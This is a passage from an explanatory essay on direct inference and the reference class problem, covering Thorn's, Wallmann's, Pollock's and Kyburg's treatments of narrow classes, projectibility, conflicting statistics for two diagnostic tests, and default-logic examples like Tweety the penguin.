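| 20% or 40% | 0.335 | 0.267 |
| 20% or 50% | 0.153 | 0.246 |
| 20% or 60% | 0.041 | 0.216 |
| 20% or 70% | 0.006 | 0.203 |

Raising the higher rate from 40% to 70% makes Bill less likely to be an NCO. This would make sense if the unit's members had been chosen at random, because a rate of 70% would then be so unlikely that we could almost ignore it. Thorn defends a similar result for cases in which we know only a range that contains the true rate. But command units aren't filled at random. The rate in Bill's unit depends on whether his company is artillery or infantry, so the sensible way to weight the two possibilities is by how common the two kinds of company are, not by how many groups of ten soldiers one could form.

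Wallmann's other objection is more damaging, because it brings back the original problem. As in Pollock's count of groups of drivers, nearly all subsets of a large class have almost the same rate as the whole. So if the broader class's rate is among the possible rates for the narrower one, Thorn's method gives almost the same result as Kyburg's condition. This helps with the southern Californians, where it restores the 0.25. But if the customer's urn had held a million balls, 490,000 of them white, and ACME had sold many times that number, Thorn's method would give a probability of about 0.5096 that her ball is red. That is practically the answer Thorn calls unreasonable, and the reasons for rejecting it don't depend on the size of the urn.

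Wallmann thinks the mistake is to treat the narrower class as an arbitrary subset, an objection that also applies to Pollock's presumption of irrelevance. In the United States, for example, smoking rates vary strongly with gender, age, education and poverty, which would be almost impossible if these groups were arbitrary subsets of the population. Wallmann uses the specificity rule to make the objection. Bill's command unit belongs to the class of all ten-member subsets of his company, but also to the narrower class of subsets that people actually use as reference classes. Rates vary much more across this narrower class of subsets, so it defeats Thorn's inference about the unit.

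### Sixteen smokers' worth of evidence

People seldom learn a range like "20% or 30%" from a reliable informant. They usually estimate the rate in a narrow class from a sample, and narrower classes have fewer members to sample. John Venn, in a passage that Wallmann quotes, said that we ignore very narrow classes for "a practical rather than a theoretical reason".

Wallmann's example is Roland, a 32-year-old Austrian. Suppose that 27.3% of male Austrians smoke, and that a survey of 16 Austrian men aged 32 finds eight smokers. The usual 95% margin of error puts the rate for this age between about 25.5% and 74.5%. The overall rate of 27.3% lies just within this range, so on Kyburg's condition Roland's probability of smoking is 0.273, as if there had been no survey. If the survey had included four more men, two of them smokers, the range would have been about 28.1% to 71.9%. The overall rate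 lies just outside this range, so instead of a precise probability we could give only a wide interval, from 0.28 to 0.72.

Wallmann objects to this kind of instability and to treating all the rates in an interval alike. A rate of 50% explains eight smokers out of 16 much better than a rate of 27%, even though both lie within the margin of error.

He proposes a Bayesian calculation instead. It starts from a prior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible rate in the narrower class before anyone looks at the sample. For this he uses what he calls the natural distribution, which describes how the rate varies among the subclasses that people actually use as reference classes. The sample then changes these probabilities by Bayes's theorem. If v is a possible rate, and the sample has k smokers among n men, the new probability of v is proportional to

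(prior probability of v) × vᵏ × (1 − v)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Roland's probability of smoking is the average of the possible rates, weighted by their new probabilities.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that rates in subclasses of male Austrians average 27.3% and have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. A standard choice of prior, the beta distribution, then has the same effect as 20 earlier observations, and Roland's probability comes to

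(20 × 0.273 + k) / (20 + n).

The last column of the table shows what happens if the prior comes from arbitrary subsets instead, assuming there are 60,000 Austrian men aged 32.

| Men in the sample | Smokers | Kyburg's condition | Wallmann's proposal | Arbitrary subsets as the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0.273 |
| 16 | 8 | 0.273 | 0.37 | 0.273 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.28 to 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.273 |
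| 160 | 80 | 0.42 to 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.274 |
| 1,600 | 800 | 0.48 to 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.279 |

On Wallmann's proposal, the probability moves smoothly from the overall rate toward the rate in the sample. In the last column it hardly moves. If men of 32 were an arbitrary subset of male Austrians, we would learn nothing about the other 58,400 from finding that 800 of 1,600 smoke, and the expected rate among those others would still be 27.3%.

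Thorn reasons differently about samples. He credits Wallmann with pointing out that his original method fails for them, and he proposes a second one. It uses the sample to calculate the probability that the rate in the narrower class lies within various distances of the sample's rate. Counting subsets then affects only how he weights the rates within each of these ranges. In his example, ten million Bavarians voted, about 20% of them for the Social Democrats, and 100,000 of the voters were from Nuremberg. In a sample of 1,000 Nuremberg voters, 40% had voted for the Social Democrats. The second method puts the expected frequency for the city between 0.386 and 0.399. With a sample of only 100 voters, the range is 0.357 to 0.394. So he and Wallmann agree that a large sample from the narrower class should outweigh the rate in the broader one.

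They differ most when the sample is small, which is also when Wallmann's answer depends heavily on the prior. If smoking rates in the relevant subclasses had a standard deviation of two percentage points instead of ten, the sample of 16 men would raise Roland's probability only to about 0.28, not 0.37. Wallmann suggests estimating the natural distribution from a survey of the direct inferences people make, but he leaves the details for later work. Whoever runs the survey will have to choose which subclasses to include. Smoking rates probably vary less from one year of age to the next than between levels of education, so a prior based on both kinds of subclass would be too wide for Roland's age and too narrow for his schooling.

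## A sea tortoise among the birds

Herman is a sea tortoise. A woman has no idea whether sea tortoises can fly. She knows that at least 90% of birds can, and that there are at least ten times as many birds as sea tortoises. If there were 1,000 birds and 100 sea tortoises, at least 900 of these 1,100 creatures could fly. She can therefore be sure that at least 9/11, or about 82%, of the creatures that are birds or sea tortoises can fly. Herman is one of those creatures, so by direct inference he can probably fly.

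Thorn adapts the example from Pollock's 1990 book. The rules for preferring narrower classes don't block the inference, because the woman has no statistics for the obvious narrower class, sea tortoises. To have a specificity defeater, she would need to know that sea tortoises are less likely to fly than members of the combined class of birds and sea tortoises.

Another of Pollock's examples combines two properties instead of two classes. Most birds can fly or swim the English Channel, because most birds can fly. A bird with a broken wing is a bird, so it can probably do one or the other. It can't fly, so it can probably swim the Channel.

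### A false defeater

Artificial classes can also defeat good inferences. Flint is a dachshund, and Thorn supposes that 40% of dogs and 70% of dachshunds live at least twelve years. If we know nothing else relevant, the probability that Flint will live that long is 0.7. But Flint also belongs to the class that consists of him and all the dachshunds that won't reach twelve. If there are 100 dachshunds, 30 won't reach twelve. If Flint is one of these, the class has 30 members and none of them reaches twelve. If he isn't, it has 31 members and he is the only one that does. The rate in this class is therefore either 0 or 1/31.

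This class is narrower than the class of dachshunds, so by Reichenbach's rule we should conclude that Flint will almost certainly die young. Even if we don't draw that conclusion, we know that Flint belongs to a narrower class with a different rate, and this defeats the inference from the 70%, leaving us with no estimate.

Philosophers call such classes gerrymandered, after electoral districts drawn to get a particular result. Hempel's class P* was one. Thorn credits Kyburg with first noticing the problem, in 1961, and points out that one can construct such a class in every case. One can also choose the result. For example, in the class of Flint and all the dachshunds that will reach twelve, the rate of reaching twelve is at least 70/71.

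### Green and grue

Kyburg and Pollock exclude these classes by requiring projectibility, an idea from the philosopher Nelson Goodman's work on induction. Suppose someone has examined many emeralds before a time t, and all of them were green. She therefore expects other emeralds to be green. Goodman defines a new word, "grue". As Thorn and Schurz (2024) explain, an object examined before t is grue if it is green, and any other object is grue if it is blue. Every emerald she has examined is therefore also grue. If she generalized in the same way, she would expect the emeralds not examined before t to be grue, and therefore blue.

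In *No Model, No Inference*, Sober separates two questions. One is why the observations should support "all emeralds are green" rather than "all emeralds are grue". The other is why they should support the prediction that the next emerald will be green rather than the prediction that it will be grue.

Being green is projectible, but being grue is not. Pollock's *The Logic of Projectibility* describes projectible conditionals, roughly, as those whose positive instances confirm their generalizations. In his 1990 book, Pollock argues that most concepts fail this test, although Goodman's examples give the impression that only a few peculiar ones do. If two properties are projectible, having both is also projectible, but having at least one of them generally isn't, and lacking one of them generally isn't either.

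Herman's class shows the problem with defining a class using "or". Suppose someone watches a thousand birds and sees them all fly. Each of them is also a creature that is a bird or a sea tortoise. If these observations supported the claim that all birds and sea tortoises can fly, they would also support the claim that all sea tortoises can fly, even though she watched only birds. So being able to fly isn't projectible with respect to creatures that are birds or sea tortoises, though it may be with respect to birds.

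Pollock requires projectibility in two places. In the statistical syllogism, F must be projectible with respect to G, which blocks the inference about Herman. In the specificity defeater, the property that defines the narrower class must be projectible. The property "is Flint, or is a dachshund that won't reach twelve" isn't projectible, so statistics about this class can't defeat the inference from the 70% figure.

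### How the bare rule defeats itself

Besides giving odd examples, Pollock argues that without the condition, the statistical syllogism would never justify any belief. In his 1983 paper, he bases the argument on Keith Lehrer's example of a horse race. Five horses can finish in any of 25 orders, all equally probable, and horse 1 wins in 24 of them. Horse 1 therefore has a 0.96 probability of winning, and it seems reasonable to believe that it will.

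But for each of the 25 orders, the probability that the horses will finish in some other order is also 0.96. We therefore have 25 equally probable statements that can't all be true, because the horses must finish in one of the orders. This is the lottery paradox with 25 tickets. "Horse 1 will win" is equivalent to one of these statements, so it is defeated along with the others.

Pollock shows that one can do the same to any belief with a probability below 1. Suppose that the probability that a certain bird can fly is 0.9. Someone is about to toss a fair coin four times, and there are 16 possible sequences of heads and tails. For each sequence, consider this statement:

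Either the bird can't fly or the coin won't land in this sequence.

The statement is false only if the bird can fly and the sequence comes up. Its probability is 1 − 0.9/16, or about 0.94, which is higher than the probability that the bird can fly. But one of the 16 sequences has to come up, so if all 16 statements are true, the bird can't fly. The bare rule therefore gives us a reason to believe the bird can fly, and a stronger reason to believe each of 16 statements that together imply it can't. More tosses would make each statement even more probable.

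The projectibility condition blocks this argument if the statements about the bird and the coin involve disjunctive properties that aren't projectible. In that case, even a high probability gives us no reason to believe them. In an ordinary lottery, "will lose" is projectible, so the conclusions about the tickets still defeat one another, as Pollock thinks they should.

Other solutions to the lottery paradox have run into similar trouble. On some formal solutions, high probability defeasibly justifies acceptance, but *Generalizing the lottery paradox* argues that a broad class of these amount to no more than the claim that a probability of 1 is enough. Projectibility may avoid this result because it isn't purely formal. "Green" and "grue" can occupy the same place in an argument, but only "green" is projectible.

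It is still surprising that projectibility, a condition on induction, should also apply to the statistical syllogism. Pollock admits that at first he used it only because it seemed to work. He later found that he could derive principles of induction from the statistical syllogism, together with related rules and a theory of direct inference. Any condition on the syllogism therefore carries over to induction, and he concludes that induction's projectibility requirement comes from the syllogism.

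### A condition nobody can analyze

The obvious objection is that Pollock hasn't explained what makes a property projectible. He grants this in his 2007 paper, calling the projectibility condition important but problematic because "no one has a good analysis of it". Thorn complains that Kyburg and Pollock add the condition ad hoc to deal with counterexamples. Hempel's requirement of maximal specificity has the same gap, because it depends on an unexplained notion of a lawlike generalization.

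People often use concepts they can't analyze, and nobody has trouble telling that "grue" is the odd one out. But the condition also has to settle less obvious cases, and a property's wording doesn't help settle them. "Horse 1 will win" is equivalent to a disjunction of 24 finishing orders. Pollock answers that one needn't express it that way. But we can express any property as a disjunction, since a dachshund is a male dachshund or a female one. We can even express "green" as one. Call something bleen if it is blue and examined before t, or green and not examined before t. Something is then green if and only if it is grue and examined before t, or bleen and not examined before t.

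In a 1986 paper, Pollock considers a gambler who believes that six tosses of a fair coin won't all land heads. This means that the first toss won't land heads, or the second won't, and so on, and Pollock rejects it because it is a disjunction. But the gambler can also put it as "there is a toss that doesn't land heads." Pollock doesn't know how "there is" affects projectibility, so he relies on the specificity defeater for this version instead.

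The condition may also exclude useful statistics. Suppose Ruth's hospital uses a single code for patients who have heart failure or kidney disease, and far fewer than 90% of the patients with this code recover. A surgeon who sees the code on a chart should stop relying on the overall rate of 90%, even if she can't tell which illness the patient has. But the code describes a disjunctive class, and if that makes the class unprojectible, she has no defeater. Pollock says only that disjunctions aren't generally projectible, so this one could be an exception, but he gives us no way to tell.

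### What we know about the rest of the class

Thorn tries to do without projectibility. He relies instead on the idea that a direct inference is reasonable only if we know of no relevant difference between the individual and the other members of the class.

Thorn's test for the urn was whether we know more about a narrower class than we would about an arbitrary group of the same size. This doesn't help with Herman, because the woman knows nothing about how many sea tortoises can fly. Thorn therefore adds a condition about the rest of the broader class. The inference from the broader class fails if we know more about what is left after taking out the narrower class than we would after taking out an arbitrary group of the same size.

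With 1,000 birds and 100 sea tortoises, removing the sea tortoises leaves the birds, and the woman knows that at least 90% of them can fly. If she removed an arbitrary 100 creatures instead, they might all be birds that can fly. She could then be certain only that at least 800 of the remaining 1,000 (80%) can fly. (Thorn gives 8/11 instead of 8/10, but this slip doesn't affect the result.) The minimum she knows for the birds is higher than this, so the condition blocks the inference about Herman. She has no other statistic to use, so she should draw no conclusion about whether he can fly. Thorn says the condition also deals with the bird with the broken wing.

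Thorn's condition seems better than projectibility because it depends on what the woman knows, not on how she describes the class. Suppose the birds and sea tortoises are the only animals on an island. "Animal on this island" sounds like an ordinary property, so Pollock's condition might let her conclude that Herman can probably fly. Thorn's condition gives the same result under either description.

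It solves only half the problem with Flint. In his artificial class, every member except Flint is certain to die before twelve, so the rate of reaching twelve among the others is 0. If we took out an arbitrary member instead, the rate among the remaining 30 or so might be 0 or 1/30. So we know of a relevant difference between Flint and the others, and can't infer from this class that he will probably die young. But the class still defeats the inference from the 70%, because we know that at most one of its members reaches twelve, far more than we would know about an arbitrary group of dachshunds.

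### Relevant statistics

Thorn therefore also requires that a statistic be relevant before we use it to make or defeat an inference. Roughly, we must be able to justify the statistic without singling out the individual. More exactly, there must be a line of reasoning that would justify our belief in the statistic and whose vocabulary can't describe a suspect class. A class is suspect if we know that it is part of the reference class, contains the individual, and fails one of the two tests for narrower classes.

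Flint's artificial class doesn't meet this requirement. We calculated its rate by supposing first that Flint won't reach twelve and then that he will, and Thorn says we can't calculate it without treating Flint separately. The class that contains only Flint is suspect, so the statistic "0 or 1/31" is irrelevant to his prospects and can't support or defeat a conclusion about him. If 70% of dachshunds reach twelve and we can justify that figure without mentioning Flint, the probability for Flint is 0.7.

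The requirement also deals with Herman. The woman calculated the 9/11 figure from what she knew about birds and the relative numbers of birds and sea tortoises. The class of sea tortoises can therefore be described in the terms she used, and it is suspect, so the figure is irrelevant to Herman. But the hospital's code can be relevant. If the hospital counted everyone with the code together, the surgeon can justify the recovery rate without separating the two illnesses, and she doesn't know which one her patient has.

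It doesn't matter how someone actually arrived at a statistic. A vet who counted Flint separately may still use the result if she could have justified it without counting him separately. Thorn makes an exception for testimony. If a friend reports the rate for Flint's artificial class and we know how the friend worked it out, hearing it from someone else doesn't make it relevant. If we don't know, the report may well be relevant. For example, if someone reliable tells us that Flint belongs to a group of about 30 dachshunds, hardly any of which will live to twelve, we should worry about him, because they might all have an inherited disease.

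To show that a statistic is irrelevant, we would have to rule out every line of reasoning that could justify it. Thorn admits this may be impossible in practice, but points out that we need only confirm that the statistics we use are relevant. He supports his diagnosis by observing that all the examples in the literature, and all those he could invent, single out a part of the class that contains the individual. This is good evidence that no other kind of example exists, but not proof.

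A bigger gap is that his definition applies only to statistics we are already justified in believing. In practice, the figure of 70% would come from records of dachshunds that have died. We can call a dachshund "twelvish" if it died at twelve or older, or if it is alive and will die before twelve. In the records, 70% of the dachshunds reached twelve, so 70% are twelvish. If we generalized from the records using this word, we would conclude that 70% of all dachshunds are twelvish. Flint is alive, so he is twelvish only if he will die before twelve, and the probability of that would be 0.7.

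We can't use Thorn's criteria to decide which generalization to trust, because they compare what we know about rates, and the two properties have the same rate in the records. We could object that Flint, unlike the recorded dogs, is alive, but this counts equally against the sensible inference. To reject the twelvish inference, we have to say that reaching twelve is projectible and being twelvish isn't. Thorn's criteria can therefore replace projectibility in the step from dachshunds in general to Flint, but not in the earlier step from the records to dachshunds in general.

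## Two positive tests for one disease

Bernard has tested positive on two unrelated tests for a disease. Of the people who test positive on the first test, 80% have the disease, and of those who test positive on the second, 75% do. Pollock (2011), in *Reasoning defeasibly about probabilities*, asks what we should conclude about Bernard if we have no statistics on people who test positive on both.

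The specificity defeater doesn't apply, because it requires one class to lie inside the other. Neither does here, since many people test positive on only one of the tests. Bernard is in the overlap, and the laws of probability allow the rate of disease there to be anything from 0 to 1.

By direct inference from the first test, the probability that Bernard has the disease is 0.8. By direct inference from the second, it is 0.75. These can't both be right, so each inference rebuts the other. If the two statistics are equally well supported, his doctor should accept neither conclusion. This is strange because a second positive test should make her more confident that Bernard is ill, but instead it prevents her from concluding that the probability is 0.8, as she could have done with the first test alone.

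Both of Bernard's tests are positive, and by the statistical syllogism each result is a reason to believe that he is ill. But the doctor needs to know how probable it is that he is ill if she has to weigh the disease against the risks of treating it.

### Two witnesses and a lottery

Bernard's doctor faces a case of collective defeat. Pollock's early procedure for such cases made the conflicting arguments alternate forever between defeated and undefeated. Koons (2025), in *John Pollock’s System*, sets out the rules of a later version, which labels the conclusions "defeated" or "undefeated" in every consistent way. Slightly simplified, the rules are:

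- If nothing attacks a conclusion or any step leading to it, it is undefeated.
- Any other conclusion is undefeated if and only if everything it was inferred from is undefeated and all its defeaters are defeated.
- A conclusion is defeated if and only if something it was inferred from is defeated or at least one of its defeaters is undefeated.

A status assignment labels as many conclusions as these rules allow. We should believe a conclusion only if it is undefeated in every status assignment.

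Suppose that Jones says it is raining, Smith says it isn't, and we consider them equally reliable. We also expect this afternoon's ball game to take place, because scheduled games usually do, but rain would defeat that expectation. There are two status assignments:

| | First assignment | Second assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Jones says it is raining | undefeated | undefeated |
| Smith says it isn't raining | undefeated | undefeated |
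| It is raining | undefeated | defeated |
| It isn't raining | defeated | undefeated |
| The game will take place | defeated | undefeated |

The two claims about rain can't both be undefeated, because each defeats the other. They can't both be defeated either, because a claim whose only defeater is defeated must be undefeated. That leaves two possible assignments, with a different claim undefeated in each, so we should believe neither claim. We should also suspend judgment about the game, so an argument we may not accept can still stop us from accepting another.

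Koons calls such conclusions provisionally defeated. A conclusion is defeated outright if no status assignment makes it undefeated. If we learned that Smith was lying, only the first assignment would remain. We should then believe that it is raining, and our reason for expecting the game would be defeated outright.

The same rules apply to the lottery paradox. Suppose there are three tickets and one winner. If tickets 1 and 2 lose, ticket 3 must win, so the conclusions that tickets 1 and 2 will lose jointly defeat the conclusion that ticket 3 will lose, and likewise for the other two tickets. In each status assignment, exactly one of the three conclusions is defeated. If none were defeated, there would be an undefeated argument for each ticket that it will win. If two were defeated, neither would have an undefeated defeater. So there are three assignments, and each conclusion is defeated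 in one of them. With a million tickets, the conclusion that a given ticket will lose is undefeated in 999,999 of the million assignments, but we still shouldn't believe it.

A more permissive rule would let us choose one assignment and believe whatever is undefeated in it. Thorn reports that Fahiem Bacchus took a "credulous" approach of this kind to conflicting direct inferences. Bernard's doctor could then choose either 0.8 or 0.75. But anyone who applied the rule to the lottery would have to pick a ticket and believe it will win.

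### Withholding judgment or giving a range

To compare the proposed solutions, suppose that Bernard had taken two weaker tests. The disease is present in 40% of people who test positive on the first and 60% of those who test positive on the second.

Reichenbach thought that no formal method could settle such a conflict. He advised collecting statistics on the overlap, which here means finding out how many of the people who test positive on both tests have the disease. This is good advice for a hospital with enough patients. But everyone belongs to many overlapping classes with different rates, and Pollock objects that if such conflicts always left us without a conclusion, direct inference would rarely give us the probabilities we need.

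In *Evidential Probability*, Kyburg and Teng (2009) want probabilities to reflect observed frequencies and to depend on everything we know about an event. According to Thorn, they resolve conflicts between overlapping classes by assigning the smallest interval that contains both rates. Bernard's probability of having the disease would then be between 0.4 and 0.6.

*A Modification to Evidential Probability* (Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg, 2013) applies this idea to rates known only as ranges. In its example, someone finds soft, red berries from the local region on a rainy day. In the past, 70% to 90% of red berries were good to eat, as were 70% to 75% of berries from the region, 35% to 45% of soft berries, and 30% to 50% of berries picked on rainy days. An earlier method of Kyburg's puts the probability that these berries are good to eat between 30% and 90%. The new method ignores the range for red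 berries because it contains the narrower range for the region, and ignores the range for rainy days because it contains the narrower range for soft berries. Combining the other two gives 35% to 75%.

Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg treat each of these two ranges as the opinion of someone with only part of the evidence, and they look for a range they could all agree on. They admit that these people would change their opinions if they knew what the others knew. This seems a serious weakness, because Bernard's doctor knows both test results. The interval is also less cautious than it looks, since nothing guarantees that the rate in the overlap falls within it.

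### Pollock's function

Pollock uses a third number, the base rate, which is the rate in a broader class that includes the other two. If the rates in the two classes are r and s, and the base rate is a, he thinks we should defeasibly expect the rate in the overlap to be

Y(r, s | a) = rs(1 − a) / (a(1 − r − s) + rs).

If 10% of the people who take the tests have the disease, the result for the two weaker tests is

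(0.4 × 0.6 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.216 / 0.24 = 0.9.

This is far outside Kyburg and Teng's interval, but an example with invented numbers shows that it can be correct. Suppose 10,000 people take both tests and 1,000 of them have the disease.

| Test results | People with the disease | People without it | Rate of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone tested | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| Positive on the first test | 600 | 900 | 40% |
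| Positive on the second test | 900 | 600 | 60% |
| Positive on both tests | 540 | 60 | 90% |

The second test detects the disease in 90% of people who have it and gives a false positive for one in 15 people who don't. The last row is based on the assumption that both rates stay the same among people who tested positive on the first test. The second test is then positive for 540 of the 600 who have the disease and 60 of the 900 who don't.

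A rate of 40% is evidence that Bernard is ill, even though it is below 50%, because it is four times the base rate. The other result is also evidence that he is ill, so the two together should make illness more probable than either does alone.

Pollock's function is easier to understand in terms of odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The odds are 2/3 for a rate of 0.4, 3/2 for a rate of 0.6, and 1/9 for the base rate of 0.1. The function multiplies the odds for the two tests and divides by the odds for the base rate:

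(2/3 × 3/2) / (1/9) = 9.

Odds of 9 correspond to a probability of 0.9. The division is necessary because each test's rate already reflects how rare the disease is. If we only multiplied, we would count its rarity twice.

If the two rates add up to 1, as they do here, the function reduces to 1 − a, where a is the base rate. With a base rate of 0.5, the probability of disease after both tests is 0.5. With a base rate of 0.7, it is 0.3, because each test result makes the disease less probable than it was before the test.

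The order of the tests makes no difference, and we can add more tests in the same way. For three tests with rates of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75 and a base rate of 0.3, Pollock gets a probability of 0.98. He also gives a version of Bernard's case in which the disease affects 60% of people with his symptoms, 70% of those who test positive on the first test, and 75% of those who test positive on the second. He mistakenly puts the probability after both tests at 0.875, which is the result for a base rate of 0.5 rather than 0.6. The correct result is about 0.82.

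The computer scientist Joseph Halpern pointed out to Pollock that with a base rate of 0.5, the function is equivalent to Dempster's rule, an established method for combining evidence. Pollock warns that ignoring a known base rate can give absurd results. Suppose that 10% of people have a disease, and that a positive result on either of two tests raises the probability to 0.4. Two positive results should raise it further, and Pollock's function gives 0.8. With 0.5 as the base rate, it would give about 0.31, so the second positive result would make the disease less probable. Even when we don't know the base rate, Pollock doesn't think we should simply assume 0.5, because the rates for the two tests are evidence about it.

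### Pairs of neighbors

Thorn resolves the conflict by finding a more specific class whose rate we can calculate without estimating anything. In his example, Robert lives in a south-facing apartment on the third floor. Car ownership is 60% among people in south-facing apartments and 40% among people on the third floor. We have no statistics on people who fit both descriptions.

Suppose each group has ten members. Pairing each person in a south-facing apartment with each person on the third floor gives 100 pairs. Both people own a car in 6 × 4 = 24 pairs, and neither does in 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. We discard the other 52 pairs, in which only one person owns a car. Both people own a car in half of the remaining 48 pairs.

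Robert belongs to both groups, so one of the original pairs consists of Robert and himself. We can't have discarded this pair, because Robert can't both own a car and not own one. By direct inference, the probability that both members of the pair own a car is 0.5, which is also the probability that Robert owns one. Everyone in the first position lives in a south-facing apartment, and everyone in the second lives on the third floor. Thorn therefore counts the class of pairs as more specific than either group, so under the preference for specific classes, we should use it.

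In general, Thorn's result is

rs / (rs + (1 − r)(1 − s)),

which is what Pollock's function gives for a base rate of 0.5. Loui had already described the same class of pairs and the same formula in 1986.

A referee pointed out that we could form groups of three, with one person from a south-facing apartment and two from the third floor, and keep those in which all three or none own a car. This class is more specific still, but it counts the third floor twice and gives a probability of 0.4. Thorn replies that we can make it more specific again by requiring the second and third members to be the same person, which returns the probability to 0.5. Someone could then form groups of four, so he proposes limiting the size of the groups. He has no direct argument for a limit, but he notes that without one, similar constructions would defeat every direct inference. For instance, if we know only that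 60% of the people in Robert's building own a car, we could pair each of them with everyone in the building, including themselves, and discard the pairs in which only one person owns a car. In about 69% of the remaining pairs, both people own a car.

The table applies all four answers to several pairs of rates.

| Rates in the two classes | Reichenbach | Kyburg and Teng | Thorn | Pollock, with a base rate of 0.1 |
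|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | No conclusion | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 and 0.7 | No conclusion | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| 0.8 and 0.75 | No conclusion | 0.75 to 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Thorn supports his results with several principles that he finds plausible. According to one, a rate of 0.5 in one class isn't evidence either way, so we should adopt the rate in the other class. He also finds it odd that Pollock's function gives 0.99 when both rates are 0.5 and the base rate is 0.01. But if only 1% of people have a disease, a positive test that raises the probability to 0.5 is very strong evidence. A second positive result, from an unrelated test of the same quality, should make the disease almost certain.

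The first row of the table is Pollock's example of the danger of ignoring the base rate. Thorn's method multiplies the odds for the two tests but doesn't divide by the odds for the base rate, so it counts the rarity of the disease twice. Thorn's conditions don't exclude this case, because they allow us to have statistics for broader classes. He accepts that a base rate can matter, but in his example it lets us deduce the exact rate in the overlap, which we can't do here.

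Thorn argues that his opponents are committed to his method because they also prefer more specific classes. Kyburg had once endorsed Loui's use of such classes, but by 1991 he had changed his mind. Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg write that methods of this sort have "clear-cut counter-examples". The first row of the table seems to be another counterexample. It suggests that the preference for specific classes, which works well for patients and drivers, can't be extended to pairs of people without further restrictions.

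Thorn's better objection is that Pollock's base rate depends on the broader class. He takes this to be the class of all objects, where almost any property is extremely rare. If we add 990,000 rocks to the 10,000 people who took the tests, the base rate falls from 0.1 to 0.001, and Pollock's function gives 0.999 instead of 0.9. But the rate of disease among those who test positive on both tests is still 90% (540 of 600). Pollock can reply that we should use the base rate for people, which is a more specific class that still includes everyone who tests positive. The doctor must therefore choose a reference class for the base rate before she can combine the tests.

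### Tests that make the same mistakes

Pollock's function gives the right result if the tests meet two conditions, which he calls Y-independence:

- Among people with the disease, those who test positive on the first test are exactly as likely as the others to test positive on the second.
- Among people without the disease, the same is true.

Pollock proves that if each test carries information about the disease, the two tests' results can't be independent both within the two groups and in the whole population. A positive result on the first test makes the disease more probable, and people with the disease are more likely to test positive on the second. In the table with 10,000 people, 15% test positive on the second test, compared with 40% of those who test positive on the first.

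This is awkward for him, because he thinks we should presume independence whenever we have no reason to doubt it. He answers that the presumption about the two groups defeats the presumption about the whole population because it is based on more information: how each test is related to the disease. For the same reason, it defeats the presumption that the second test is irrelevant, which would have left the probability at 0.4. So Pollock does resolve the conflict by specificity, but he applies it to estimates of rates, not to classes of patients.

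Y-independence can easily fail. Suppose both tests react to a harmless antibody, so all 600 healthy people who test positive on the second also test positive on the first. If nothing else changes, 1,140 people test positive on both, and 540 of them, about 47%, have the disease. That rate is well below Pollock's 90% and within Kyburg and Teng's interval.

Pollock defends the presumption with the same kind of counting argument he used for drivers with girlfriends called Martha. He counts the ways of choosing which people test positive on each test that would match the first three rows of the table. In about 95% of them, between 88% and 92% of the people who test positive on both tests have the disease. The 95% figure rises in larger populations, so he concludes that we should expect a rate of about 90%.

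Thorn objects that this leads to implausible certainty. If the two rates are 0.4 and 0.6, the base rate is 0.5, and the population is large enough, we would have to be practically certain that the rate in the overlap is almost exactly 0.5, though we have never observed anyone in it. Thorn's own method makes no claim about the rate in the overlap. Its calculation of the rate among pairs is, as he says, "above reproach". But most of the pairs consist of two different people, and his last step treats Robert paired with himself as a typical pair. Loui acknowledged that using the class of pairs is like assuming independence.

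Wallmann raises a more basic objection, that real reference classes are not arbitrary subsets. Similarly, Kyburg calls it "generally unwarranted" in *Semantics for Probabilistic Inference* (2013) to assume that a subset has the same rate as the larger class. The objection is especially strong here because two tests for the same disease may well look for the same substance in the blood, and then they will tend to make the same mistakes.

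Pollock considers the worry that the cases we care about are highly structured, and so might all be among the rare exceptions. He replies that an arbitrary set of cases has probability 0 of consisting entirely of exceptions, and that we can't ask for a better guarantee. But the worry was that the cases we care about are not an arbitrary set. His more helpful reply is that many exceptions to one of his principles can be predicted from another, as when a second test with a known rate defeats the presumption that the probability stays at 0.4. However, this works only for exceptions that follow from probabilities we already know, and the doctor couldn't discover the antibody from the statistics.

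In Bernard's case, the best reason to accept Pollock's result is that the tests are unrelated. If one measures a substance in the blood and the other is a scan, they probably go wrong for different reasons, and a doctor who knows this doesn't need the counting argument. If she knows nothing about how the tests work, she should allow for the possibility that they make the same mistakes. Suppose that, before seeing Bernard's results, she thinks the tests are equally likely to be Y-independent or to both react to the antibody. Double positives are nearly twice as common if both tests react to the antibody, so Bernard's results are evidence that they do. The probability that he has the disease is then (540 + 540) / (600 + 1,140), or about 0.62.

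## A penguin and the logic of exceptions

Birds fly. Penguins are birds, but they don't fly. Tweety is a penguin. Anyone who hears this concludes, without needing a percentage, that Tweety doesn't fly. Researchers in artificial intelligence wanted programs to draw the same conclusion from the rules alone, and Tweety became their standard example.

A logic that allows exceptions doesn't automatically give this result. In Raymond Reiter's 1980 default logic, "birds fly" becomes the rule that if something is a bird, and nothing we believe rules out its flying, we may conclude that it flies. "Penguins don't fly" becomes a rule of the same form. Applying either rule to Tweety blocks the other, so there are two acceptable sets of conclusions, and Tweety flies in one of them. Delgrande and Schaub write in *Compiling Specificity into Approaches to Nonmonotonic Reasoning* that many early systems,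 including default logic, have no account of specificity.

### Reading specificity off the rules

One approach is to work out which rule is more specific from the rules themselves. The example can be drawn as an inheritance network, a diagram with links from Tweety to "penguin", from "penguin" to "bird" and from "bird" to "flies", and a negative link from "penguin" to "flies". David Touretzky's test counts "penguin" as closer to Tweety than "bird" because a path runs from Tweety through "penguin" to "bird". Information from the closer class takes precedence. Counting links would be less reliable, because adding a true but redundant link from Tweety to "bird" would put Tweety one link away from both classes. Touretzky's test would still count "penguin" as closer, because the path through "penguin" would still be there.

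David Poole compared arguments by asking which facts would be enough to make each one apply. If we know that an animal is a penguin, we can argue that it doesn't fly, but we can also argue that it is a bird and therefore flies. If we know only that it is a bird, we can make just the second argument. The first argument is therefore more specific.

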